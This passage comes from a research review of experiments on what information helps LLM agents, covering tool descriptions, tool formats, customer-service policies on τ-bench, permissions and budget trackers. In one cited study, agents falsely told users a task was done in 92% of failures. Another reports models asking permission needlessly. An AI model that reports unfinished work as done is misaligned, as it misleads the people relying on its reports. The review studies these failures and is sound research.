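GLM-4.5 probably gained nothing from the new descriptions. It could not run the 33 tasks on managing code repositories with them, and its scores by area on the other 198 tasks work out to 54 successes with the old descriptions and 56 with the new ones.

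Performance fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and area, the 16.7% reported in the abstract. In three of these, the model solved one fewer task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved five fewer web-search tasks, but the researchers had replaced the benchmark's search service. The study therefore gives little reason to think that fuller descriptions do harm.

The gains were also concentrated in finance, which makes up a sixth of the benchmark but accounts for more than half of the additional successes. All four models improved on finance tasks by at least 15 points.

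### The parts that mattered

Hasan and colleagues also tested shorter descriptions in five combinations of model and task area, and no selection of parts was best in all five. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines, 57.5% with the full description, and 40% with only the purpose and parameter explanations, which was no better than its score with the original description. On map tasks, the full description did best, at 31%, compared with 20% for only the purpose and guidelines.

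There are 40 finance tasks, so the ten-point difference between the best selection and the full description is four tasks, which is less than one standard error if the runs are independent. The gap between 67.5% and 40% is 11 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. The formula for V suggests a reason for this larger gap. The input schema already gives the model each parameter's name and type, so an explanation often repeats information the model has. By contrast, the guidelines for the share-price tool advise setting the end date a day late, which an agent could otherwise learn only by noticing that a day is missing.

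Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but with 19 to 55 tasks per combination, only a large effect would have been significant.

### The same actions as tools or as commands

An agent can also reach a service through shell commands, and developers disagree about whether that works better than MCP. Most comparisons don't resolve this because they change several things at once. For example, SWE-agent's commands changed both what the agent could do in one step and what it saw. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* by Shi, Pang and Li (2026) keeps the possible actions identical.

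Its software starts from a single list of actions with their inputs and presents it either as MCP tools or as shell-style commands. To go to a greenhouse, the agent either fills in a destination field in a structured tool call or types a go-to command followed by the destination. The software translates both into the same internal action, which it checks and executes with the same code. The model, starting state, task information and step limits are also the same. The two versions differ in how the agent sees its options, how it must write its choice, and how it receives errors and results.

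Six models attempted 134 household chores in ALFWorld, 100 purchases in WebShop and 100 science exercises in ScienceWorld, all simulated in text. Scores are out of 100, with the score for commands listed before the score for MCP.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8, 41.8 | 58.3, 64.1 | 41.0, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8, 35.1 | 59.5, 56.8 | 46.9, 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7, 20.1 | 59.5, 64.4 | 39.5, 35.1 |
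| Qwen3-32B | 73.9, 78.4 | 61.6, 65.7 | 61.3, 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3, 95.5 | 83.0, 83.5 | 77.5, 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7, 67.2 | 84.5, 83.3 | 51.2, 54.0 |

MCP did better in eight of the 18 comparisons and commands in ten. Qwen3-14B's drop on ALFWorld, from 76 completed chores to 27, is far too large to be noise. The other 17 differences average half a point in MCP's favour, and most are so small that they could be chance in a single run of about 100 tasks. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, scores with the two formats never differed by more than four points. The format can matter a great deal for a particular model on a particular kind of task, but neither format is better in general.

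Some of the damage occurs because actions are hard to write correctly. In one WebShop task, the agent had to find a men's dress shirt. It put the search phrase in single quotation marks, but the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early and made the command invalid. Having to retry changed the course of the run, and the agent reached the step limit without buying the shirt. With MCP, where an apostrophe doesn't cause this error, the same model succeeded. Shi and colleagues added a repair step that lets the agent correct the wording of its chosen action but not change the action itself. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, this raised the score by 0.8 to 9.0 points across the three environments and two formats.

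The format also seems to affect what agents decide to do. In 94.3% of the 2,004 paired runs, the two versions differed in substance, usually because the agent chose a different action. Two runs with the same format would also differ sometimes, so the format can't explain all of these differences.

### Anthropic's tests of its own tools

Anthropic published several measurements in 2025 of different ways to present tools. The company makes money when developers build on Claude, and it disclosed little about the tests.

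*Writing effective tools for agents*, a post from September 2025, describes how Anthropic staff had Claude analyse records of agents at work and rewrite the company's internal tools for Slack and Asana. The rewritten tools scored higher than the ones people had written, on tasks that weren't used in the rewriting. Testing on separate tasks is a better design than most company reports use, but Claude could change the tools themselves as well as their descriptions, so the gain may not come from the descriptions alone. Anthropic also credits refined descriptions for a record score by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, but gives no score for the same model with the old descriptions. In the post's clearest example, a small one, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which skewed the results, and Anthropic corrected this by changing the search tool's description.

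*Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives scores for three features. The first, tool search, keeps most tool definitions out of the context window until the model searches for a tool it needs. On internal tests with large collections of MCP tools, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The gain was much smaller for Opus 4.5, but tool search removed a similar share of each model's failures, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. The second feature lets developers attach sample calls to a tool. It raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on what the post calls complex parameter handling. The third, programmatic tool calling, lets the model call tools from code it writes, so it adds a capability more than information. It raised accuracy from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval.

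The post doesn't give the number of tasks, the number of runs or any error margins, so readers can't calculate the noise in any of these results. Anthropic found a gain from sample calls, while Hasan and colleagues found no significant effect of examples. They could both be right if examples help with tools that have difficult parameters and do little for simple tools. Anthropic chose tests in which the parameters were the hard part, where an example can show a date format or a combination of optional fields that the schema doesn't specify.

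Tool search gives the model fewer tool descriptions at a time. An independent experiment supports the idea that descriptions of irrelevant tools hurt performance. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 tasks that each required one tool call. Adding one unneeded tool with a similar description lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 71.0%, or 14 fewer correct tasks. Sadani and Kumar built a system similar to tool search that cut tool definitions from 47,300 to 2,400 tokens per turn in a simulation, but they projected its effect on task success without running any agents.

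### False information and missing information

Inaccurate tool descriptions are common. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) altered descriptions and found that their accuracy significantly affected which tool a model picked, but it did not measure whether the model then completed a task.

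Few experiments compare the harm from false information with the harm from missing information, and the two closest ones point in opposite directions.

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write a short program calling several tools and get one chance to run it. With accurate documentation, a plain GPT-4o agent succeeded on 71.3% of tasks. Cutting the documentation short lowered its success rate to between 35% and 38%, while keeping the full text but scrambling the parameter names lowered it only to 60.0%. Missing information did about three times as much damage as false information, but the comparison is uneven because shortening a description removes many facts, while scrambling names corrupts only one kind.

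A second agent drew up a checklist from the documentation and used the checklist to correct its program before running it. It outperformed the plain agent when the documentation was accurate, scoring 83.1%, and also when the documentation was merely short. With scrambled names, it dropped to 42.1%, well below the plain agent, because the checklist made it enforce the documentation's errors.

*Experience Rot* by Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compares agents that have correct, incorrect or no information about the same fact. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail client and changed one detail of each without announcing it. For instance, priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in another. Real services differ in the same way, including two MCP servers for the task manager Todoist. The documentation for the test task list gave the range, 1 to 4, but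 not which end was highest. Some agents had first completed a similar task in which the user explained the numbering. These are the averages for six models and four such changes.

| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| Experience with the current version | 100% |
| No experience | 63% |
| Experience with the old version | 23% |

Missing information lowered performance by 37 points, and outdated information lowered it by 77. An agent that doesn't know the direction of a scale has a fair chance of guessing correctly, but an agent given the wrong direction starts with the wrong value every time and succeeds only if it checks the result. The services in the experiment accepted wrong calls without returning an error, so nothing prompted the agents to check. In 92% of the failures, the agents told the user that the task was done.

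The false information also stopped agents from looking for correct information. In another part of the study, agents could find complete documentation with one search. Agents without experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, while those with outdated experience succeeded on 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. Many made the old call even when the current tool definition in their context listed the new field. One model noticed that a field had been removed from the definition but used it anyway because it had worked before.

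An outdated fact is wrong itself and, in the formula for V, also lowers *q*, the chance of finding the right one. However, the outdated information in this experiment was the agent's own successful call, which may be more persuasive than a line in a description. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested written text by adding outdated examples with old field names to the descriptions while leaving the current schema correct. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, or four tasks out of 300. Renaming the parameters lowered it by 0.7 points. Both drops are about as large as the variation between their runs on unchanged tools. But agents do not generally discount written errors, since they mostly obeyed the outdated context files that Xu and Wu tested. Those files gave orders, whereas the old examples only illustrated a tool whose correct definition was beside them.

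Leaving details out of tool descriptions can do little harm if the agent learns them another way. In *PREPING* (2026), agents practised with a set of tools and stored what they learned for later tasks. Removing the parameter descriptions hardly affected their later performance, while adding documentation for unrelated tools lowered it more. Accurate documentation can also hinder an agent. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the official manuals of two business platforms, ERPNext and ServiceNow. The ERPNext manual helped because it contained record names that the agent couldn't find by exploring the system. The ServiceNow manual led the agent to use needlessly complicated methods, and reading it took up many of the agent's tool calls.

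Xu and colleagues also tested remedies for outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the user's request, raised it to 99%, but the same instruction barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling the agent to check the stored result after each change worked in both cases, with success rates of 91% with complete documentation and 69% without the answer. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three for an agent with up-to-date experience.

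## Rules and permissions in customer-service and workplace tasks

An agent can learn from a tool description how to cancel an airline booking, but not whether a particular customer is entitled to cancel. Businesses put these rules in a written policy and include it in the agent's prompt. The best-known test of such a policy's value is *τ-bench*, a benchmark released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) describe how the benchmark works and what happened when they removed the policy.

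The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change a database, and it has to obey the policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the size of a refund.

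### A flight change that the policy forbids

In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or failing that, to cancel and rebook. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 18:00 the day before. Under the policy, nobody can change a basic economy booking, and customers can cancel one only within 24 hours of buying it. The policy also gives the current time, 15:00, so the booking is 21 hours old. The agent must refuse the change but may offer to cancel, which it could not do after 18:00. The customer decides just to cancel.

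An agent with only the tools could not work out the airline's rules on changes and cancellations. Its functions change flights and cancel bookings, and the database shows the ticket type and time of purchase, but not that either affects what the agent may do. A model might guess that cheap tickets come with restrictions, but it could hardly guess this airline's exact terms.

The software enforces some rules itself. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and can correct itself. But the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, although the free allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin class. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an agent that had not loaded the policy section on baggage allowances. It entered two paid bags when the right number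 was zero, charged the customer $100, and failed the task in all six attempts. In response, the researchers left the policy unchanged and added an instruction to load the booking section whenever a customer wants to change baggage.

In the formula for V, *q* is high for an enforced rule, because the agent can discover the rule from a failed call, and close to zero for an unenforced one, like the submission phrase in the Django task.

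### Scores without the policy

GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks with the policy in its prompt. Without the policy, its airline score fell to 10.8%. Its retail score fell much less, and weaker models' scores dropped only slightly even on airline tasks.

The airline result is too large to be luck. If each score came from a single run of 50 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of about eight points. But 10.8% of 50 is not a whole number, so that score must be an average over several runs, which makes the actual standard error lower.

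The domains differ partly because retail rules are easier to guess. Yao and colleagues describe the airline policy as more complex, with ad hoc restrictions on combining payment methods, checking bags and changing flights, some of which vary by membership level and cabin class. An agent can also infer some retail rules from the names of its tools. For example, a function called exchange_delivered_order_items strongly suggests that the agent can't exchange an order that is still on its way.

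Weaker models could lose fewer points when the policy was removed. A model that passes 10% of tasks with the policy can lose at most ten points without it, and a model that can't apply a chain of conditions gains little from reading them. In the formula, *p* is then barely higher than *r*, so V is small however important the rules are.

The experiment removed the whole policy document, which contains the rules but also explains the databases and the procedures for each type of request. The document also gives the current time, which an agent needs to apply a 24-hour limit. Yao and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so the drop in performance on airline tasks reflects the loss of the whole document.

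### Rules built into the scoring

Part of the loss follows from how the benchmark defines success. If the policy forbids what the customer asks for, the correct final database is often the same as the starting one. An agent that doesn't know the rule and grants the request will fail, however well it uses the tools.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, or 19 out of 50, and 6% on the retail tasks. Without the policy, GPT-4o passed an average of 5.4 airline tasks, so it must have failed at least 13 of the 19 that require no action. Even with the policy, it scored slightly lower than the agent that does nothing.

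The share of forbidden requests could account for most of the difference between the domains. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies the tasks in the successor benchmark, which uses revised versions of the same two domains. The agent has to prevent a forbidden change in 24 of 50 airline tasks but only 7 of 114 retail tasks. If knowing the policy raised success on those tasks by 50 points and made no difference to the others, the overall gain would be 24 points in airline and three in retail, which is close to the observed pattern. This is only a rough illustration, because the policy also matters for permitted requests, such as those involving baggage.

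The gain from knowing the rules is real, because businesses want their agents to refuse forbidden refunds. But its size depends on how often the benchmark's designers have customers ask for something forbidden. The gain is not evidence that the policy made GPT-4o better at searching databases or planning.

The scoring also doesn't always reflect the value of following a rule. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before making certain changes, but an agent that skips this step can still pass if it leaves the database in the correct state.

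Faulty tasks make the measurement less exact. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists at least eight whose answer keys violate the airline's policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task, while one that has never seen the policy may pass. These errors probably made the policy look less useful than it was.

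### Newer models and invented rules

GPT-4o is now an old model, and no one appears to have repeated the τ-bench experiment with a leading 2026 model. The closest study, *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a weaker open model and made-up policies. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted to train policies into models to shorten the prompt, since the policy takes up about 35% of the input on τ-bench. They generated policies with arbitrary rules nested one, two or three levels deep.

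| Qwen3-32B, policies covering five types of task | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| Only a policy number, after 1,000 training examples | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Only a policy number, after 30,000 training examples | 78% | 42% | 36% |

The middle row is the closest to deleting the policy. It doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because training on a few examples can also damage a model, but one would expect a score near zero for rules that nobody could guess. In the last row, the model recovers much of the loss by learning the rules from examples.

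On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same model passed 31 of 115 with the policy in its prompt. After training on 282 examples, it passed 27 without the policy, and with extra training on the policy's content it passed 33. These are single runs, and differences of two to four tasks could easily be due to chance. The lack of a large drop is consistent with the 2024 finding that retail agents can manage without the policy, but it is weak support because the model had been trained first.

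Models can also fail to apply a policy that is in their prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always had the full policy, but its success rate was 84% when the policy covered three types of task with one level of conditions and zero when it covered twelve types with three levels.

Repeating the relevant rules beside each request might help. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, adding a short checklist of rules, a reminder of earlier requests and a list of suggested tools to each customer message. The airline score rose from 42.4% to 47.2%, but the retail score fell from 60.5% to 58.3%. Each change amounts to two or three tasks, so neither is convincing. The three additions were also tested together, so the results don't isolate the effect of repeating the rules.

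### Two versions of a telecom policy

A policy can also explain how to do the work, and then it is useful even when the scoring doesn't reward obedience. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which a customer's phone has lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agent can switch on roaming in the customer's account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to ask. The tests check only whether the phone works at the end.

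The telecom policy is mostly a troubleshooting manual. Barres and colleagues compared their original version with a more specific one that sets out the workflow for each type of problem. They tested both with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, in three settings.

| Setting | What the agent has | Effect of the step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A customer to guide, and the policy | Slightly better |
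| No customer | A written summary of the problem, and control of every tool | Slightly better |
| Solution supplied | A customer to guide, and the exact list of actions that fixes the phone | Worse |

In the first two settings the agent has to find the faults itself, so a workflow that specifies what to check next reduces the reasoning it has to do. The researchers were surprised that the same text hurt an agent that already had the solution, and suggest that it caused confusion. One plausible mechanism is that the workflow sets out a step-by-step diagnosis, while the plan lists the repairs. An agent that tries to follow both will take the customer through unnecessary checks, and each extra exchange is another chance to make a mistake. In terms of V, the workflow had only drawbacks in this setting, because the plan already supplied the useful information it contained.

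The gains in the first two settings are too small to rely on with 114 tasks. They are also much smaller than the effect of having to work through a customer, which lowered GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Language models drafted the policies from the tasks and their solutions, so the manual suits these faults better than a real company's manual would. Every agent had one version of the manual or the other, so the experiment does not measure how much having a manual helps compared with having none.

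Hejman (2025), writing for a consultancy, reports a larger gain in *Tau² Benchmark*. Hejman had Claude rewrite the telecom policy as numbered steps, yes-or-no decisions and reminders of common mistakes. With the rewritten policy, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%. The test covered 20 tasks with two attempts each, so the gain is five more successes in 40 attempts, slightly more than one standard error if the attempts are treated as independent. Hejman reports that the full GPT-5 scores about 97% on telecom, so a better policy would have almost no room to improve its score.

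The most informative recent comparison is by Kang and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4. They had the model turn each domain's policy into a workflow graph, a map of the steps and decisions for every type of request. They then tested the graph in two ways, either putting it in the agent's own prompt or giving it to a second model that tracked the conversation and gave the agent its next step. The table counts only tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

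| What the agent had | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 40 tasks | Telecom, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary policy | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| The workflow graph in its own prompt | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Advice from a second model using the policy text | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Advice from a second model using the graph | 31 | 29 | 27 |

With the graph in its prompt, the agent completed three more telecom tasks, which could easily be chance, and nine fewer retail tasks, a drop of about twice the standard error for independent runs. The kind of rules in each domain may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom policy's requirements have to happen in a set order, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. A retail agent mostly needs to check a few conditions before it acts, so a map of ordered steps adds a lot of text for little benefit.

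The same graph was far more useful when a second model read it and told the agent only the next step. On telecom, the agent completed 27 tasks with this setup and 14 when the second model worked from the plain policy, so the extra model alone doesn't account for the gain. However, the second model also stopped the agent's first unauthorised change after each customer message, so it did more than give the agent information.

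### Telling agents what they may do

Many workplace agents have limits on which files, accounts and actions they may use, rather than a long policy to follow. Telling an agent about those limits could plausibly help it finish more tasks, make fewer calls that get blocked and request approval unnecessarily less often. Vendors supply this information, as OpenAI does for Codex. But no published experiment appears to have measured all three outcomes for the same agent under the same restrictions, both when it was told about them and when it wasn't.

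Telling an agent its limits should often improve task completion only slightly when a sandbox enforces them, as the software does with some airline rules. The information should help more when nothing stops the agent from breaking a rule, as with the baggage charge, or when a forbidden action can't be undone.

The closest experiment, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), examines whether models act or ask first. It uses 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the request, but deleting it permanently may not be. Three computer-science students labelled each scenario, and ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

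Three of the models also decided cases in which a written rule determined the answer. The last column shows the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and their accuracy on cases where they should ask.

| Model | Agreed with the students on whether to act, no explicit rule | Held back when most students would act | Correct with a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.4% | 22.3% | 100% |
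| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.1% | 20.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 29.0% | 97.3% |

With a written rule, the models made six errors in total, all of them unnecessary questions. They also made the right choice at all 17 decision points that Pochampally adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks. Explicit permission therefore seems to remove most of the doubt about whether to ask. However, comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of a rule, because the cases with rules were different from those without. The scenarios without rules were also ambiguous by design, and the students often disagreed about them, so no model could have scored close to 100%.

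Another part of the study used twelve pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had requested the proposed action. For example, the same calendar edit might follow a request to move a meeting to 3 PM or a request merely to review the calendar for conflicts. When the user hadn't requested the action, the share of trials in which a model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. The students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the twelve unrequested cases most students would still have acted. The models' decisions evidently depend heavily on the scope of a request. Adding a sentence that grants wider permission might therefore prevent many needless questions, but Pochampally did not test this.

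These results may not apply to agents that carry out tasks themselves. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to do the tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of its runs with tools. If an agent rarely asks, telling it that it needn't ask can't prevent many questions. A needless question also doesn't usually stop the agent from completing the task. When an agent asked a simple permission question and received a yes, it went on to make the tool call in 117 of 120 cases, so permission in advance would mostly have saved one exchange with the user.

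PolicyGuard, one of the systems Kang and colleagues tested, checks each database change the agent proposes. If a change breaks the policy, PolicyGuard blocks it and returns the requirement the agent missed. With GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks, success on forbidden requests rose from 86.5% to 100%, as expected when software blocks forbidden changes. Success on permitted requests went from 43.3% to 44.2%, or one more success in 104 attempts. The agent already had the policy in its prompt, so this test measures the value of a timely reminder, which did almost nothing to help the agent complete permitted requests.

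An agent can also know a rule but lack the facts it needs to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) presents 120 cases in which tools return ordinary business data without the details the policy depends on. Suppose an agent may send a document only to certain colleagues, but nothing it can see identifies them. It needs the missing fact about the document or the colleague, or an instruction to ask someone who has it, because stating the rule more clearly won't help.

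## Telling agents their remaining budget and time

Agents can rarely look up the limits on their own work. In the Django example, the harness sets the 250-step limit, and no command in the container reveals it. An agent can count its steps and often read a clock, but it can't work out how much it has left without knowing the limit. It learns the limit only when the harness stops it, which is too late to use the information.

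For a hidden limit, *q* is therefore close to zero in the formula for V, which leaves V = *p* − *r*. The size of this difference depends on how tight the limit is. An agent that would finish in 20 steps gains little from knowing that it has 250. If it would normally take 60 steps and has only 50, knowing this lets it cut its exploration short and submit something. Knowing about a generous limit can also help, because an agent that would have stopped at its first plausible answer might keep looking.

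### A running count of tool calls

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on web research. The largest benchmark they used, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. The agent has one tool that returns search results with short snippets and another that fetches web pages. Each tool has its own budget, and the run ends when the agent answers or uses up either budget.

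The basic agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls without any information about its remaining budget. The researchers' Budget Tracker explains the budgets in the opening prompt and recommends how to use them at each of four levels of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, for example, the agent should run three to five varied searches at once and open up to two or three pages. Below 10%, it should make at most one more call, and only if the call is necessary and uses little of the budget. The tracker also adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool after every tool response.

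Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Such close averages are to be expected, because an agent that can't see its budget can't adapt to it, and the budget of 30 ran out on only 9% of questions. Liu and colleagues regard this rigidity as the basic failure of standard agents, but the more useful finding is that the agent usually stopped on its own with most of the larger budget unspent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did search more with the larger budget (29.93 times against 22.77), probably because the smaller one had cut it off on 43% of questions.

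These are the success rates at each limit for which the researchers give both figures. The limit applies to each tool separately on BrowseComp and to all tool calls combined on the other two benchmarks.

| Tasks and model | Limit | Without tracker | With tracker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| | 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% | 2.0 |
| τ²-bench retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 7.7 |
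| | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | 2.4 |
| | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.6 |
| | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 7.0 |

The BrowseComp gains are small. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.5% with a budget of 30 and 12.4% with a budget of 50, although it searched almost equally often, so a two-point difference could be noise. The consistency of the gains is stronger evidence that the tracker helps. With a budget of 100, it raised the average score of each of the three models on each of the three web benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and nine gains out of nine would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

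Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 matched the basic agent with a budget of 100 and cost 31% less. When both agents had a budget of 10, however, the one with the tracker cost 31% more because it searched more and opened nearly twice as many pages.

The SWE-bench result is far too large to be noise. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker added 93 solved tasks out of 500, while the average number of calls hardly changed (46.0 without it, 45.7 with it). This was slightly more than the 82 tasks added by raising the limit to 60 without the tracker. The tracker probably helped because an agent has to submit its repair before the harness stops it, and an average of 46 calls out of 50 suggests that many runs were stopped before they did so. With a limit of 70 calls, the tracker added only 35 tasks. The gain would probably be much smaller under the benchmark's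 more usual limits, such as 250 steps.

### Planning, checking and trying again

The researchers also built a fuller system, BATS, around the tracker. It divides the clues in a question into those that can generate candidate answers and those that can only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what the agent has tried. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with every clue. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, BATS accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries a different one. It keeps making new attempts until one of its budgets runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

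With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, against 12.6% for the basic agent. A rough division based on the ablation attributes 2.0 of those 12 points to the tracker alone, 4.1 to planning and checking, and 5.9 to repeated attempts. Most of the improvement therefore comes from procedures that use the budget, not from the agent's knowledge of it. BATS also made about 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost roughly eleven times as much. On a sample of 200 questions, it still did better than a majority vote over repeated runs of the basic agent with a similar number of calls, so the extra spending doesn't explain the whole improvement.

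### The number and the advice

The tracker always combined the remaining budget with advice on how to use it, and Liu and colleagues never tested the budget figure by itself. LangChain's time warnings were similarly combined with six other changes. Liu and colleagues argue that the tracker makes agents more deliberate, and point out that it led Gemini to read more full pages per search. But the advice recommends how many pages to open, so it could have caused that shift.

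The retail result also suggests that some of the benefit comes from the wording. Without the tracker, the agent averaged 6.59 calls and performed identically with limits of 30 and 50, so neither limit constrained it. The tracker still raised its score by 4.2 points at the higher limit. This may be chance, since the standard error is about three points even if all the attempts were independent. If the gain is real, it came from encouragement to use the available calls well, because the agent had no cut-off to avoid.

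A negotiation experiment separates the effect of the number from that of other cues much better. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents play a hiring manager and a job candidate who had four to six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. The agents had no clock, but they knew that the software deducted the time it would take to speak each message aloud. In one condition, they learned the total time only at the start. In the other, each message also came with a note such as "137 seconds left".

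With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the notes raised the number of deals from 12 to 97 in 300 negotiations. The deals were worth about as much to the two sides combined as before, so the agents weren't simply accepting bad terms. The same model reached agreement at least 98% of the time when it had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, which rules out a general inability to negotiate.

The researchers then tried two substitutes for the countdown. One repeated the original time limit on every turn, and the other told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves. The table shows how much each method changed the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two values because the researchers reran it alongside each substitute.

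| Model | Total repeated | Agents estimate the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 points | +12.4 points | +28.0, +27.0 points |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +34.0 | +20.7, +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | −2.0 | +9.0, +19.0 |

Repeating the total time reminded the agents of the deadline but gave them no new information, and it helped much less than the countdown, so the current time remaining matters for these three models. However, GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better than with the countdown when it was told to work out the time, and also when a fixed note on every turn said that the deadline was approaching and it should act with urgency. That note contained no number and never changed, so it was closer to an instruction than to information about the time left.

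A fixed instruction to hurry suits negotiations in which agents hold out too long, but it would probably hurt performance on BrowseComp, where they stop too early. Telling agents how much time or budget remains can help in both situations, provided the model knows how to use that information.

The countdown's value also depended heavily on the deadline. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking time, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit, and from 83% to 96% with a 60-second limit. With limits of 120 seconds or more, the agents always reached a deal with or without the countdown. Only five of the ten model configurations improved significantly, and some closed almost no deals under any condition.

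Where the budget is stated may matter less. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), moving a reasoning budget between the user's message, the system prompt and the start of the model's reasoning changed accuracy only marginally. However, the test used reasoning problems without tools, so the result may not apply to agents that use them.

### Clocks and dates

A model has no internal clock. It processes tokens, and the time each one takes depends on the hardware, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains. In the paper's tests, models did no better than chance at picking which of two tasks would take them longer when the one that looked more complex was not necessarily slower.

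Agents with tools can compensate for a poor sense of elapsed time by reading timestamps. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents to estimate how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With the full record available, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. Without timestamps and other time cues, they were typically off by a factor of 5.4, while those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. The test did not measure whether time information helped the agents finish their work.

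There is less evidence on telling agents the current date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether agents consider how much time has passed when they decide to call a tool, for instance to refresh information that may be stale. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that agents in that study kept making mistakes even when they had timestamps. This finding concerns tool-call decisions and doesn't compare agents' success rates with and without the date. An agent in an ordinary container can get the date with one command, so the V of providing it should usually be small. Providing the date matters more when the clock is fictional, as in τ-bench's airline tasks.

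### Stopping early when the context window seems full

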